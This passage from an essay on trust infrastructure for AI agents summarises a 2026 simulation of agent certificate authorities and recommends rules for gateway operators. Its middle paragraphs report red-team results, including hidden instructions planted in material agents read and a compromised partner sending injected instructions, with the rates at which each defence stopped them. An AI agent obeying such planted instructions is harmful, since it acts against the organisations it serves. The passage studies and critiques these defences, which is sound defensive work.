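#### A simulation of eight agent CAs

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations without a central authority. The organisations had university-style offices such as admissions and financial aid. Each had a team of five agents and its own CA, which could vouch only for that organisation. Partners exchanged their CAs' public keys, and each could stop accepting another at any time.

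The researchers ran 14 kinds of attack, each in five wordings, with five older language models. Only two of the eight organisations took part in these tests. The researchers added their defences one at a time, and a panel of models judged whether each attack had failed. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no defences to 84% with all of them, although they worked out some figures by reasoning instead of testing. Hidden instructions in the material an agent reads succeeded about as often with the defences as without them.

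One attack tested the effect of revoking trust in a compromised partner, which sent material containing a hidden instruction. The attack failed 37% of the time without a check on partners, and 93% of the time once the receiving organisation had marked the partner as revoked. The remaining 7% was five trials, four of which were scored as successful attacks because no judge returned a verdict.

The test shows that software will refuse a partner on its blocked list, which is reassuring but not surprising. It leaves out everything that made withdrawing trust from Symantec difficult. Nobody had to gather evidence or persuade other organisations to act. The test also included no way to spread news of a block and did not measure how long recovery takes. All eight organisations ran inside one program, so no message could arrive late.

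The rule that each CA vouches only for its own organisation produced the more useful result. In the simulation, checking this rule stopped every attempt by a CA to vouch for another organisation's agent, while relying on the models to detect these attempts stopped 75%.

The drawback of doing without a central authority is that each pair of organisations has to decide separately whether to trust each other. Eight organisations form 28 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If one of the thousand failed, the other 999 would each have to hear about it and update their own lists.

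Large gateway providers and card networks are probably the nearest thing agents have to browser makers, because each already screens requests for many businesses. If a few of them published a common list of issuers with their reasons, an issuer they dropped would lose most of its value. Some run their own identity schemes, so they would share Google's conflict of interest. They should at least let a business override the list, as Chrome does for companies that install a removed root themselves.

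### Before the first agent issuer fails

Symantec's removal took so long partly because Google and Mozilla had to work out the procedure while the problem was growing. Agent issuers are still small, so gateway operators have time to put four things in place.

- Entry and exit rules, published before any issuer joins. An issuer should disclose its owners, log its registrations and accept limits on the names it can sign for. The rules should say who decides on a removal and what counts as repeated failure, but they also need room for a case like TrustCor's, where the problem is the company and not its certificates.
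- A second, independent issuer for each operator. The operator should send some real traffic through it every few months, to find any supplier that has stopped accepting it before an emergency does.
- A cutoff by date that gateways have tested. The date should come from an outside log, since the issuer may lie about it. Chrome has a setting that lets website owners simulate a cutoff before it happens, and gateway software should have one too. Providers could also create a test issuer and remove it once a year to see which gateways fail to notice.
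- A deadline for incident reports. The web's 72 hours is too long when an agent may finish its work in minutes, so 24 hours for a first notice seems more reasonable, with 14 days for the full account. Missing the deadline should itself count as a failure. Symantec took more than a month to disclose what its partners had done, and most of it came out only in answer to questions.
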